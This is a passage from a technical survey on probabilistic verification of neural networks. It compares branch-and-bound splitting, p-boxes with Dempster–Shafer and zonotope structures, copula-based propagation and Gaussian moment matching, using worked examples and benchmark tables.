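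PV and BaB-prob also use the linear bounds differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where they split. PV counts a box only if the bounds prove that the output has the right sign everywhere in it, as in a worst-case proof. BaB-prob, like PROVEN, measures the probability of the part of a region where the linear bound has the right sign, so it benefits when noise on many pixels cancels out. This probably explains why PV did worse than PROVEN on several image networks even though PV can split and PROVEN can't. A method that split boxes but measured probabilities as BaB-prob does might do better than PV on images.

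The settings also affect the results. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PV and BaB-prob processed only four boxes or branches at a time, although PV is designed for large batches. The noise was also very weak. On MNIST, it had a 99.7% probability of falling within a ball of radius 0.02. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the noise is equally strong in every pixel, its standard deviation is about 0.0007 per pixel, or roughly a sixth of a grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Stronger noise would make more neurons unstable, so BaB-prob would have more neurons to split.

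### From guaranteed bounds to confidence bounds

Each bound on a branch is the probability of a polytope, which is as difficult to compute in BaB-prob as in ProbStar. With Gaussian inputs, a branch with t split neurons generally requires an integral in t + 1 dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras considered this too slow for their experiments and instead estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. Their theorems concern guaranteed bounds, but the success rates in the table count decisions that hold only with a certain confidence.

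They calculate the confidence from Bernstein's inequality, which limits the error of a sum of independent random variables with known variances. Let ε be the margin by which the estimated lower bound on the safe probability exceeds η, let N = 100,000, and let V be the sum of q(1 − q) over all branches, where q is the branch's lower bound. The probability of an error this large is then at most

exp(−Nε² / (2V + 2ε/3)).

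For η = 0.95 and a single branch, a margin of 0.3 percentage points is enough to bring this below 10⁻⁴. With very many small branches, V can approach 1, and the margin must be about 1.4 points. More than 99.5% of the successful runs reached a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴, and the rest still counted as successes.

The actual confidence may be lower. The inequality requires the true value of V, but the program uses an estimate. The program also checks the result after every round of splitting and stops at the first check that passes, whereas the formula covers only one check chosen in advance. If each of 1,000 checks has an error probability of up to 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.1. Truncation matters much less, since it can lower a safe probability of 0.95 only to 0.947.

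With a Monte Carlo step, BaB-prob gives only a confidence bound. Running the network on random inputs also gives such a bound. It would also need about 100,000 samples for a margin of 0.3 points, but it requires no linear bounds and works for a network of any depth. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to establish the correct answers for their small test networks. BaB-prob therefore has an advantage over sampling only if a calculation that gives guaranteed bounds replaces the Monte Carlo step.

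PV, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, avoids the problem because it needs only the probabilities of boxes. One could also bound the probability of a polytope by filling it with boxes and covering it with others, but the number of boxes would again grow rapidly with the number of inputs. Botev's simulation estimates the probability by averaging weights. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the largest possible weight is a strict upper bound on the polytope's probability. Adding these bounds over all violating pieces would give a guaranteed upper bound on p. But for a result like the one on N₁,₆, the sum would have 80,621 terms, and the slack in each would add up.

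## Guaranteed bounds when the input distribution is only partly known

Most of the methods so far need the exact input distribution, but engineers often know less. They may know that a sensor's error is Gaussian with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66, or know how each input varies but not how the inputs depend on each other. A guaranteed bound must then hold for every distribution that fits what they know.

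A p-box describes such partial knowledge of a single variable X. It consists of two cumulative distribution functions F̲ and F̄ with

F̲(x) ≤ P(X ≤ x) ≤ F̄(x) for every x.

For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, the lower curve is Φ(x − 1) and the upper curve is Φ(x). If we know only that X lies in [−1, 1], the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at x = −1 and the lower curve does so at x = 1. If we know the distribution exactly, the curves coincide. A p-box can therefore express a worst-case range, an exact distribution, or anything in between. It usually also includes distributions that the analyst did not intend. The first p-box above, for example, contains many non-Gaussian distributions. These extra distributions can widen the resulting bounds but can't make them false.

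### Intervals that carry mass

To compute with a p-box, one replaces it with a finite list of intervals, each with a probability mass, where the masses add up to 1. This is an interval Dempster–Shafer structure, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It leaves open where in an interval the mass lies. For any set S, the belief is the total mass of the intervals that lie inside S, and the plausibility is the total mass of the intervals that intersect S. The true probability lies between the two:

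Bel(S) ≤ P(X ∈ S) ≤ Pl(S).

Monniaux's lists of regions worked similarly but stored only upper limits on the masses, so they gave no lower bounds.

To convert a p-box, we cut the probability scale from 0 to 1 into N equal steps. Step i becomes an interval of mass 1/N that runs from the point where F̄ reaches (i − 1)/N to the point where F̲ reaches i/N. For a uniform variable on [−1, 1] and N = 2, this gives [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. If the whole range may be shifted by up to 0.1 in either direction, the intervals become [−1.1, 0.1] and [−0.1, 1.1]. Increasing N narrows the intervals, but never below a width of 0.2, because a finer grid can't remove the uncertainty about the shift.

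The next table shows how two such structures propagate through the first neuron of the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with independent inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. Addition combines every interval of x₁ with every interval of x₂ and multiplies their masses. ReLU is applied to the end points of each interval and does not change the masses.

| x₁ | x₂ | Mass | x₁ + x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
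|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | 1/4 | [−2, 0] | 0 |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | 1/4 | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 1/4 | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1/4 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

Only the last interval contains values above 1, and it also contains smaller values, so the probability that the neuron's output exceeds 1 is between 0 and 1/4. The exact probability is 1/8.

As with Monniaux's lists, every addition multiplies the number of intervals. Programs therefore merge intervals after each operation, replacing several with one that covers them all and carries their total mass. If we merge the first two sums in the table into [−2, 1] and the last two into [−1, 2], ReLU gives [0, 1] and [0, 2] with mass 1/2 each. The upper bound on the probability of exceeding 1 then rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

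### Dependence between inputs

The table multiplies masses, which is correct only for independent inputs. Suppose instead that we know the marginals (the distributions of the single inputs) but nothing about how x₁ and x₂ depend on each other. In the running example, a violation never occurs if x₁ ≤ 0 and always occurs if x₁ > 1/2. In between, it occurs when |x₂| > 1 − x₁. The marginal of x₁ alone gives P(x₁ > 1/2) = 1/4 and P(x₁ > 0) = 1/2, so

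1/4 ≤ p ≤ 1/2

for every possible dependence.

Both bounds, 1/4 and 1/2, are attainable. If x₂ always equals x₁, then for x₁ between 0 and 1/2 we have |x₂| ≤ 1/2 ≤ 1 − x₁, so no further violations occur and p = 1/4. To attain p = 1/2, let |x₂| = 1 − x₁/2 whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 1/2, and choose the sign of x₂ by a fair coin toss. This spreads |x₂| evenly over the range from 3/4 to 1 and uses up exactly the probability of 1/4 that the uniform marginal puts there. For all other values of x₁, draw x₂ uniformly from [−3/4, 3/4]. Both inputs are still uniform on [−1, 1], but now every positive x₁ leads to a violation. Mixing the two constructions produces every value of p in between, including the 5/16 that independent inputs give.

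Knowing that the inputs are uncorrelated would not narrow this range. The coin toss already makes the correlation zero in the second construction. In the first, we can set |x₂| = |x₁| and toss a coin for the sign of x₂, which makes the correlation zero and keeps p = 1/4.

A copula describes the dependence separately from the marginals. It replaces each input with its quantile level Fᵢ(Xᵢ), which is uniform on [0, 1] for a continuous input, and C(u₁, u₂) is the probability that the two levels are at most u₁ and u₂. By a theorem that Abe Sklar proved in 1959, every joint distribution has the form

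P(X₁ ≤ x₁, X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)).

Independence corresponds to C(u₁, u₂) = u₁u₂. Every copula, whatever the dependence, satisfies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0) ≤ C(u₁, u₂) ≤ min(u₁, u₂).

The upper bound describes inputs that always rise together, and the lower bound describes inputs that always move in opposite directions. Testing a network under these two extremes is not enough, because other cases can give probabilities outside the range between them. In the running example, the extremes are x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁, and both give p = 1/4. Independence gives 5/16, and the worst case is 1/2.

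### Zonotopes that carry mass

Even if the inputs are independent, the neurons are not, because they share inputs. Let A and B be the two ReLU outputs of the running example. A method that keeps a separate structure for each neuron must allow for any dependence between A and B. Since A + B > 1 requires A > 1/2 or B > 1/2, each of which has probability 9/32, p ≤ 9/16. Since A > 1 always causes a violation, p ≥ 1/8. These are the best bounds that the two separate distributions allow, so finer intervals cannot improve them. The dependence between the inputs is known here, but the method loses this information in the first layer.

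The same limit appears in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024), on a test network with the same two hidden neurons. One of the network's outputs is at least 2 with probability 1/4. With 1,000 intervals per input, separate structures bounded this probability between 0.062 and 0.502.

Their remedy is to attach the masses to zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + Γε, where c is a centre, Γ is a matrix, and every entry of ε ranges over [−1, 1]. Neurons that depend on the same entry of ε stay linked. The method combines the intervals of all the inputs at the start. Each combination is a box, with the product of the intervals' masses as its mass, and becomes one zonotope. Affine layers map zonotopes exactly. For an unstable neuron with preactivation z in [l, u], the method sets λ = u/(u − l) and replaces ReLU(z)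 with

λz − λl/2 − (λl/2)ε′,

where ε′ is a new entry of ε. This covers the band between the lines λz and λ(z − l), which contains the ReLU's graph.

At the output, belief and plausibility are computed as before, with zonotopes in place of intervals. Belief and plausibility bound p because each zonotope contains every output its box can produce. The bounds hold for any input distributions within the p-boxes, as long as the inputs are independent. In the running example, four zonotopes already give 0 ≤ p ≤ 1/2, while separate structures built from the same intervals give only 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. On the test network, 1,000 intervals per input gave bounds of 0.25 and 0.251.

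The number of zonotopes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but it stays the same from layer to layer, so no merging is necessary. For property φ₂ of the ACAS Xu networks, Goubault and Putot divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, giving 600,000 zonotopes. They chose these numbers by hand. An automatic procedure, which started with one interval per input and refined the most influential ones, took 112 seconds on N₁,₆ and gave an upper bound of 0.028.

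The table compares the method with ProbStar, which splits on neuron activations and here discards stars with a probability below 10⁻⁵. The first four rows show results for ACAS Xu networks with property φ₂, and the last two for rocket lander networks.

| Problem | Bounds, zonotopes | Time | Bounds, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ | 0 to 0.020 | 46 s | 0.000003 to 0.053 | 207 s |
| N₂,₉ | 0 to 0.077 | 51 s | 0.0003 to 0.107 | 505 s |
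| N₃,₁ | 0.017 to 0.088 | 44 s | 0.031 to 0.073 | 203 s |
| N₃,₇ | 0.0001 to 0.136 | 44 s | 0.002 to 0.075 | 331 s |
| Rocket 0, first property | 0 to 0.034 | 78 s | 0.000000004 to 0.067 | 1,159 s |
| Rocket 1, second property | 0 to 0.001 | 69 s | 0 to 0.016 | 449 s |

On the nine ACAS Xu networks tested on φ₂, the zonotopes were 3.5 to 10 times as fast as ProbStar, although they ran on a single core and ProbStar ran on up to eight cores of a slightly faster computer. The gap between the bounds averaged 0.074 for the zonotopes and 0.070 for ProbStar. On the rocket networks, the zonotopes gave narrower bounds in all four tests. These experiments used ordinary Gaussian inputs cut off at three standard deviations, so they show how fast the method is but not how wide its bounds become for a real p-box.

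Goubault and Putot also confirm that ProbStar's probabilities are estimates. They reran its full calculation, which discards no stars, for N₁,₆ on eight, four and one cores and got 0.0000156, 0.0000068 and 0.0000072. For N₁,₇ and property φ₃, where ProbStar should report 0.9866, the full calculation gives 0.9769, which is outside ProbStar's bounds of 0.9801 and 0.9804 for the same problem. The zonotope method proves in a quarter of a second that this network violates φ₃ on its whole input region.

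### Sampling from p-boxes

The bounds from zonotopes may be wide because the p-box itself allows a wide range of probabilities, or because the ReLU relaxation is loose. The set-based calculation can't separate the two causes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses this by sending samples through the network, which needs no relaxation.

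Sampling from a p-box is harder than sampling from a distribution. The obvious approach uses an outer loop to pick a distribution from the p-box and an inner loop to draw inputs from it. The online text *Imprecise probabilistic models of uncertainty* explains that this is inefficient when the p-box does not come from a family with a few parameters, since describing an arbitrary curve between F̲ and F̄ takes many parameters. One can instead draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and take the whole interval between the points where F̄ and F̲ reach u. But this again requires propagating intervals through the network, and the random draws give only confidence bounds.

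Chwiałkowski and colleagues cover the input p-boxes with samples. They prove that if the covering is dense enough, the propagated samples represent the output uncertainty accurately, and they give bounds on the error. A finite set of samples can miss the worst case, so the range of results is guaranteed only after it is widened by the proven error. Like splitting into boxes, dense coverings generally take a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

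They tested the method on ACAS Xu, both on its own and as a check on the 2024 bounds. The check works because sampling can make the range too narrow, while the zonotope relaxation can make it too wide. If the sampled range is nearly as wide as the zonotope bounds, most of the width comes from the p-box. If it is much narrower, either the relaxation is loose or the samples missed part of the range, and the error bound limits the second possibility.

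### Structures joined by copulas

The zonotope method requires independent inputs because it multiplies their masses. *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs* (Gray, Forets and colleagues, 2024) used copulas to propagate dependent p-boxes through differential equations. The seminar talk *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* (Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda) applies this approach to neural networks.

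They assume a known copula C. An interval of x₁ corresponds to a range of quantile levels [a₁, b₁], and an interval of x₂ to a range [a₂, b₂]. The mass of the combination is the copula's volume on this rectangle,

C(b₁, b₂) − C(a₁, b₂) − C(b₁, a₂) + C(a₁, a₂).

For each combination, the program records which interval each neuron's output falls in. Adding up the masses of the combinations gives a copula for the next layer, so the dependence that the network itself creates is no longer lost. The table shows the resulting bounds on the probability that the test network's output is at least 2 when the inputs are independent.

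| Inputs, intervals per input | Separate structures | Joined by a copula | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Uniform, 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.248 to 0.252 | 0.25 to 0.251 |
| Gaussian, 10 | 0 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.98 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Gaussian, 1,000 | 0.003 to 0.182 | 0.064 to 0.093 | 0.066 to 0.067 |

With 1,000 intervals, the copula removes most of the slack, but it takes 3.4 to 3.9 seconds, about twice as long as the zonotopes. With ten intervals and Gaussian inputs, it makes the upper bound much worse. This is probably because ReLU maps all negative values to 0, which creates a point mass there. The copula is not uniquely defined below that point mass, so the program merges intervals near 0. The method extends easily to sigmoid and tanh networks, which create no point mass. Goubault and colleagues used it on sigmoid networks with up to eight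 layers that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. These networks take the positions of two trains and the speed of one as inputs, and some tests used Gaussians with uncertain parameters.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, June 2026) drops the assumption that the copula is known. It encloses the copula between two functions Q̲ and Q̄, which can be the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds if the dependence is completely unknown. The mass of a combination is then uncertain too, so each interval has a lower and an upper mass. A list of intervals with these lower and upper masses is called an interval belief structure. The lower mass is computed with the volume formula, using Q̲ in the terms with a plus sign and Q̄ in the terms with a minus sign. The upper mass is computed with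 Q̲ and Q̄ swapped. If the quantile levels are also uncertain, the lower mass uses the smallest possible rectangle and the upper mass uses the largest.

In the running example with unknown dependence, each quadrant of the input square has a mass between 0 and 1/2, compared with exactly 1/4 under independence. These limits are correct, but taken separately they allow the two right-hand quadrants any total mass from 0 to 1. That total must be 1/2, because x₁ is positive with probability 1/2. A linear program could enforce this constraint by maximising the mass of the undecided and violating boxes subject to the marginals.

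Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that each affine step and each activation encloses all distributions compatible with its input. The final belief and plausibility therefore bound p for every permitted combination of marginals and copula. They also prove that their copula bounds for each layer are as tight as possible on the grid, given that at least one true copula lies between them.

ReLU again loses information, because its rule merges every interval whose lower end is at most 0 into one. In the first table of this section, it merges all four sums, so the neuron's output becomes [0, 2] with mass 1 and we no longer know how the probability is distributed within that range. Finer grids leave some intervals strictly above 0, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the lists grow again at every affine step. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues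 leave an implementation and benchmarks to future work, and they expect to need better merging rules to keep the computation manageable.

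## Approximating layer outputs by their mean and covariance

The methods with guaranteed bounds describe a distribution using many regions, and the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs or unstable neurons. Moment matching instead stores only the mean of each neuron in a layer and the covariance of each pair, and treats the layer's outputs as if they were Gaussian with these moments. It estimates the violation probability p, with no guarantee about the error.

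### The rules for one layer

An affine layer Wx + b maps a mean m and covariance Σ to Wm + b and WΣWᵀ, as it does for Gaussian clusters, and this rule is exact for every distribution. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both have mean 1 and variance 1, and their covariance is 1/4, then z = 2x₁ − x₂ has mean 1 and variance 4 + 1 − 4 × 1/4 = 4.

For ReLU, the mean and variance of z are not enough, because the result also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a Gaussian z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Frey and Hinton (1998), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, give the formulas

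E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

Var[ReLU(z)] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − E[ReLU(z)]²,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. If the z above is Gaussian, then μ = 1 and σ = 2, and its rectified value has mean 1.396 and variance 2.214. The mean rises and the variance falls because ReLU replaces the negative values, 31% of the distribution, with zero.

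### The covariance of two rectified neurons

The next affine layer also needs the covariance of every pair of rectified neurons. Earlier methods approximated it, for example with a formula that holds only for preactivations with mean zero. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived an exact series. For two jointly Gaussian preactivations with correlation ρ and rectified values r₁ and r₂,

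Cov(r₁, r₂) = Σ (ρᵏ/k!) · Dₖ(1) · Dₖ(2), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Dₖ(i) is σᵢᵏ times the k-th derivative of E[rᵢ] with respect to μᵢ. With a = μ/σ, the first four values of Dₖ for a ReLU are

σΦ(a), σφ(a), −σaφ(a) and σ(a² − 1)φ(a).

Since Φ(a) is the probability that a neuron is on, the first term of the series is the covariance of the preactivations multiplied by both neurons' probabilities of being on. The later terms correct for the bend at zero.

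The proof starts from the fact that E[r₁r₂], as a function of the two means, is the product of two ReLUs smoothed by a two-dimensional Gaussian. A Fourier transform turns the smoothing into a multiplication, and the correlation ρ then appears in only one exponential factor. Wright and colleagues expand this factor in powers of ρ and transform back, which turns the coefficient of each power into derivatives with respect to the means.

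For two standard normal preactivations with ρ = 1/2, the exact covariance after ReLU is 0.1453. One term of the series gives 0.1250, two give 0.1449, and four match the exact value to four decimals. At the same correlation, with means between −5 and 5, Wright and colleagues found a largest error of 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an approximation from 2019. The series also works for the step function and for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, but each activation function needs its own derivatives, and convergence is slower when ρ is close to 1 or −1.

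Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, give a formula for ReLU without a series. With a = μ₁/σ₁, b = μ₂/σ₂ and c = √(1 − ρ²), it is

E[r₁r₂]/(σ₁σ₂) = bφ(a)Φ((b − ρa)/c) + aφ(b)Φ((a − ρb)/c) + c²φ₂(a, b; ρ) + (ab + ρ)Φ₂(a, b; ρ).

The functions φ₂ and Φ₂ are the density and cumulative distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. Thompson and McCrory derive the formula by multiplying the known moments of a Gaussian pair restricted to positive values by Φ₂(a, b; ρ), the probability that both neurons are on. Φ₂ must be computed numerically, but this takes only a one-dimensional integral.

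### Where the error enters

If the network's inputs are Gaussian, the preactivations of the first layer are exactly Gaussian, because they are weighted sums of the inputs. The formulas then give the exact moments of the first hidden layer and, for a network with only one hidden layer, the exact mean and variance of the output. Thompson and McCrory checked this on a network with two inputs and 12 hidden neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. Across 40 test cases, the formulas differed from estimates based on a million random samples by about 0.00007 for the mean and 0.00001 for the variance. As the sample size grew from a thousand to a million, these differences shrank in inverse proportion to its square root, as expected if they come from sampling alone.

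The method is no longer exact from the second hidden layer on. That layer's preactivations are weighted sums of rectified Gaussians, which are not Gaussian, but the method applies the Gaussian formulas to them anyway. Suppose z is standard normal, r = ReLU(z), and the next neuron computes ReLU(−r). Since r is never negative, this neuron is always 0. But r has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and a Gaussian with these moments is negative with probability of about 0.25, so the method assigns the neuron a mean of 0.086.

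*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) uses step functions to show that the error has no upper limit. In its example, a hidden neuron takes the values 0 and 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. The output is α if the hidden value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%, so the method predicts an average output of 0.023α, and this error grows in proportion to α.

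The approximation is often much better in wide layers. Each preactivation is then a sum of many terms, which is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem if no small group of terms dominates and the terms are not too dependent. But this justification is loose, and Wright and colleagues list a theory of when it applies as an open question. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses higher moments to track the departure from a Gaussian in wide networks. Kuang and Lin have shown that the general problem is #P-hard, a result they recall in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2025), so no efficient method is likely to be accurate for every deep network.

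Wright and colleagues tested how much the error matters in practice. They generated random ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, estimated the output variance from 75,000 samples, and divided this estimate by the variance from moment matching. They also divided it by the variance from PL-DNN, a 2018 method that replaces the network with a piecewise linear approximation. The table gives the average ratio and its standard deviation over 200 repetitions. The last row gives the range of average ratios over the ten outputs of a trained digit classifier.

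| Network | Moment matching | PL-DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 1.010 ± 0.011 | 1.155 ± 0.311 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 1.016 ± 0.017 | 1.067 ± 0.419 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 1.007 ± 0.006 | 1.222 ± 0.240 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | 1.009 ± 0.007 | 1.184 ± 0.347 |
| Trained on MNIST | 1.001 to 1.009 | 1.382 to 1.733 |

Moment matching underestimates the variance in every row, but only by about 1%. An error of this size has little effect on an estimate of p. For a threshold four standard deviations from the mean, it lowers the Gaussian tail probability by about 8%. Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution can cause a much larger error in that tail probability, and these tests did not measure the shape.

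### Keeping only the variances

To save computation, one version of the method stores each neuron's variance and sets all covariances to zero. Kuang and Lin show with a simple network that this can cause large errors. The network copies a standard normal input X to m hidden neurons and averages them, so its output is X again, with variance 1. Without covariances, the method treats the copies as independent and computes a variance of 1/m. The method can also overestimate the variance. The difference of two copies is always 0, but the method computes a variance of 2.

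The first kind of error makes the output look more certain than it is, and it is common. Kuang and Lin found output distributions that were too narrow in many of their tests on random and trained networks.

However, propagating the full covariance matrix takes much more computation. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, processing one input takes about n² multiplications, and so does updating the variances alone. Computing WΣWᵀ takes about 2n³. With 1,000 neurons per layer, propagating the full covariance takes about as much computation as running the network on 2,000 inputs. The ReLU step adds only about kn² operations for a series with k terms. Memory is another limit. The first layer of the digit classifier that Wright and colleagues tested has 25,088 outputs, so its covariance matrix has 629 million entries.

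This is why some current methods for large networks still keep only the variances. One is *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to networks whose weights are already fixed. It also simplifies the activation step by taking the means from an ordinary run of the network and calculating the variances from the slope of each activation function at the mean. For the neuron with mean 1 and variance 4 from the start of this section, this leaves both values unchanged after ReLU, while the correct values are 1.396 and 2.214.

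### Residual networks and an error bound

Many modern networks use residual layers, which add a linear function of the input to the output of the activation function: ReLU(Wx + b) + Cx + d. The two parts depend on the same input, so the covariance of their sum also needs the covariance between a rectified neuron and a linear function v of the input. Kuang and Lin derive it from Stein's identity, a form of integration by parts for Gaussians. For ReLU, the result is

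Cov(ReLU(z), v) = Cov(z, v) · Φ(μ/σ).

For example, if x is standard normal, then x + ReLU(x) has variance 1 + 0.341 + 2 × 1/2 = 2.341. Ignoring the covariance between x and ReLU(x) would give 1.341.

For a single layer with Gaussian input, Kuang and Lin give exact formulas for five activation functions: ReLU, GELU, the step function, the sine and the probit function (a rescaled Φ). Their covariance formula for ReLU is the same as Thompson and McCrory's, but they derive it as a limit of their GELU formula. They have no formula for softmax, so the method does not cover the attention layers of language models.

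For deeper networks, Kuang and Lin prove how fast the error of moment matching shrinks as the input noise weakens. They define the error as the largest difference between the true and approximate output distributions in the average of any test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1. If the inputs have standard deviations proportional to ε, this error is at most a constant times ε⁴. Linearisation, which replaces the whole network with its tangent at the mean input, generally has an error proportional to ε². Halving weak noise therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 16 with moment matching and about four with linearisation.

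The proof expands the test function around the mean output. The constant, linear and quadratic terms have the same average under both distributions because the means and covariances match. The cubic term depends on the skewness of the output. A Gaussian input has no skewness, and the layer adds skewness only of order ε⁴, the same order as the remaining terms. Each later layer multiplies the error it receives by a constant that depends on its weights and activation function, and adds a new error of order ε⁴.

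This theorem does not give a usable bound on p. It requires activation functions with four bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU and the step function. (The Wasserstein distance, for which other methods prove bounds, requires only a bounded slope.) The violation probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which the theorem does not permit as a test function. When the noise is weak and the mean output is safe, p is also often much smaller than ε⁴, so an error of that size could hide it.

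Kuang and Lin tested the methods on 36 networks with three inputs and either five hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 layers of 100. The inputs were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 10. For each method, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between its Gaussian and the Gaussian with the output's true mean and variance, which they estimated by sampling. At a standard deviation of 10, the median divergence for linearisation was 340 times that for moment matching. For two versions of the unscented transformation, which estimates the moments from a few selected inputs, it was 33 and 2,000 times as large as for moment matching. At a standard deviation of 0.1, moment matching had a lower divergence than linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

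In these comparisons, the computed means and variances are much more accurate than those of the earlier methods. The comparisons don't measure how close the output is to a Gaussian, because the reference distribution is Gaussian.

Moment matching took 88 milliseconds on a wide residual network and 24 on a deep one, while running 65,536 samples took 1.79 and 0.88 seconds. In the time moment matching took, one could run about 3,200 samples on the wide network or 1,800 on the deep one, enough to estimate a violation probability near 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.01. The samples also give a confidence bound. The standard error of a sampled probability depends only on the probability and the number of samples, so Kuang and Lin's claim that the computation needed for Monte Carlo sampling grows exponentially with the number of inputs does not apply to violation probabilities.

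### From moments to a violation probability

If the output has mean m and variance s², the Gaussian estimate of the violation probability is Φ(−m/s). In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. Exact integration gives each ReLU output a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9, with a covariance of −1/36 between them. The mean of f is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and its variance is 2/9 + 2/9 − 2/36 = 7/18. The next table compares the resulting estimate with two others. The true violation probability is 0.3125.

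| Source of the moments | Mean | Variance | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integration | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.297 |
| Exact integration, covariance dropped | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.309 |
| Gaussian formulas for ReLU | 0.349 | 0.454 | 0.303 |

The exact moments give the worst estimate. Dropping the covariance makes the variance too large, which happens to offset part of the error from assuming a Gaussian shape. For another threshold or another network, the two errors could add up instead.

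The last row shows what moment matching would compute. The method treats the preactivations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as jointly Gaussian. Since they are uncorrelated, it treats them as independent and computes a covariance of 0 between the two ReLU outputs. Its estimate of the violation probability, 0.303, is too low for the uniform inputs. Because the method uses only the mean and covariance of the inputs, it would return the same estimate for Gaussian inputs with the same moments. Its mean and variance would then be exact, but the estimate would be too high, since the true violation probability would be 0.266.

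The Gaussian approximation becomes less reliable further from the mean. The following table compares the true probability that f falls below various thresholds with the Gaussian estimate based on the exact moments. The last column gives a guaranteed upper bound on this probability from the same moments.

| Threshold | True probability | Gaussian estimate | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3125 | 0.297 | 0.778 |
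| −0.5 | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.359 |
| −0.9 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.204 |
| −0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.017 | 0.182 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.179 |

The Gaussian estimate is a third too low at −0.5 and almost seven times too high at −0.99. It puts 1.6% of the probability below −1 and 14% above 1, though f can't take values in either range. It also misses the 1/4 probability that both neurons are off, which makes f exactly 1.

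The guaranteed bound comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean m and variance s². The probability of a value at least λ below the mean is at most

s²/(s² + λ²).

The proof uses an arbitrary t ≥ 0. Whenever f ≤ m − λ, the square (m − f + t)² is at least (λ + t)². The average of this square is s² + t², so by Markov's inequality the probability is at most (s² + t²)/(λ + t)². Setting t = s²/λ minimizes this ratio and gives the bound. For a violation in the running example, λ = m = 1/3, so p ≤ (7/18)/(7/18 + 1/9) = 7/9.

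No better bound follows from the mean and variance alone, because a variable that equals 0 with probability 7/9 and 3/2 with probability 2/9 has the same two moments. But interval bounds prove that f ≤ 1, which rules out the value 3/2 and allows Markov's inequality to give a better bound without the variance. Since 1 − f is never negative and has mean 2/3, it exceeds 1 with probability at most 2/3, so p ≤ 2/3. The two guaranteed methods, worst-case bounds and exact moments, can therefore be worth combining.

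Cantelli's inequality requires the true moments, or at least a proven lower bound on the mean and upper bound on the variance. Thompson and McCrory's formulas give the true moments, apart from rounding errors, for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. For deeper networks, moment matching gives only approximate moments, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. The bound is also too loose for strict requirements. To prove p ≤ 0.0001, the mean must be 100 standard deviations above the threshold, whereas 3.7 would be enough if the output were Gaussian.

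Moments are most useful when the user wants the mean and spread. A Kalman filter, for example, tracks a system's state from noisy measurements and stores only a mean and a covariance at each step, which is why *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* applies moment matching there. In wide networks, the estimate of p may also be good if the threshold is within one or two standard deviations of the mean.

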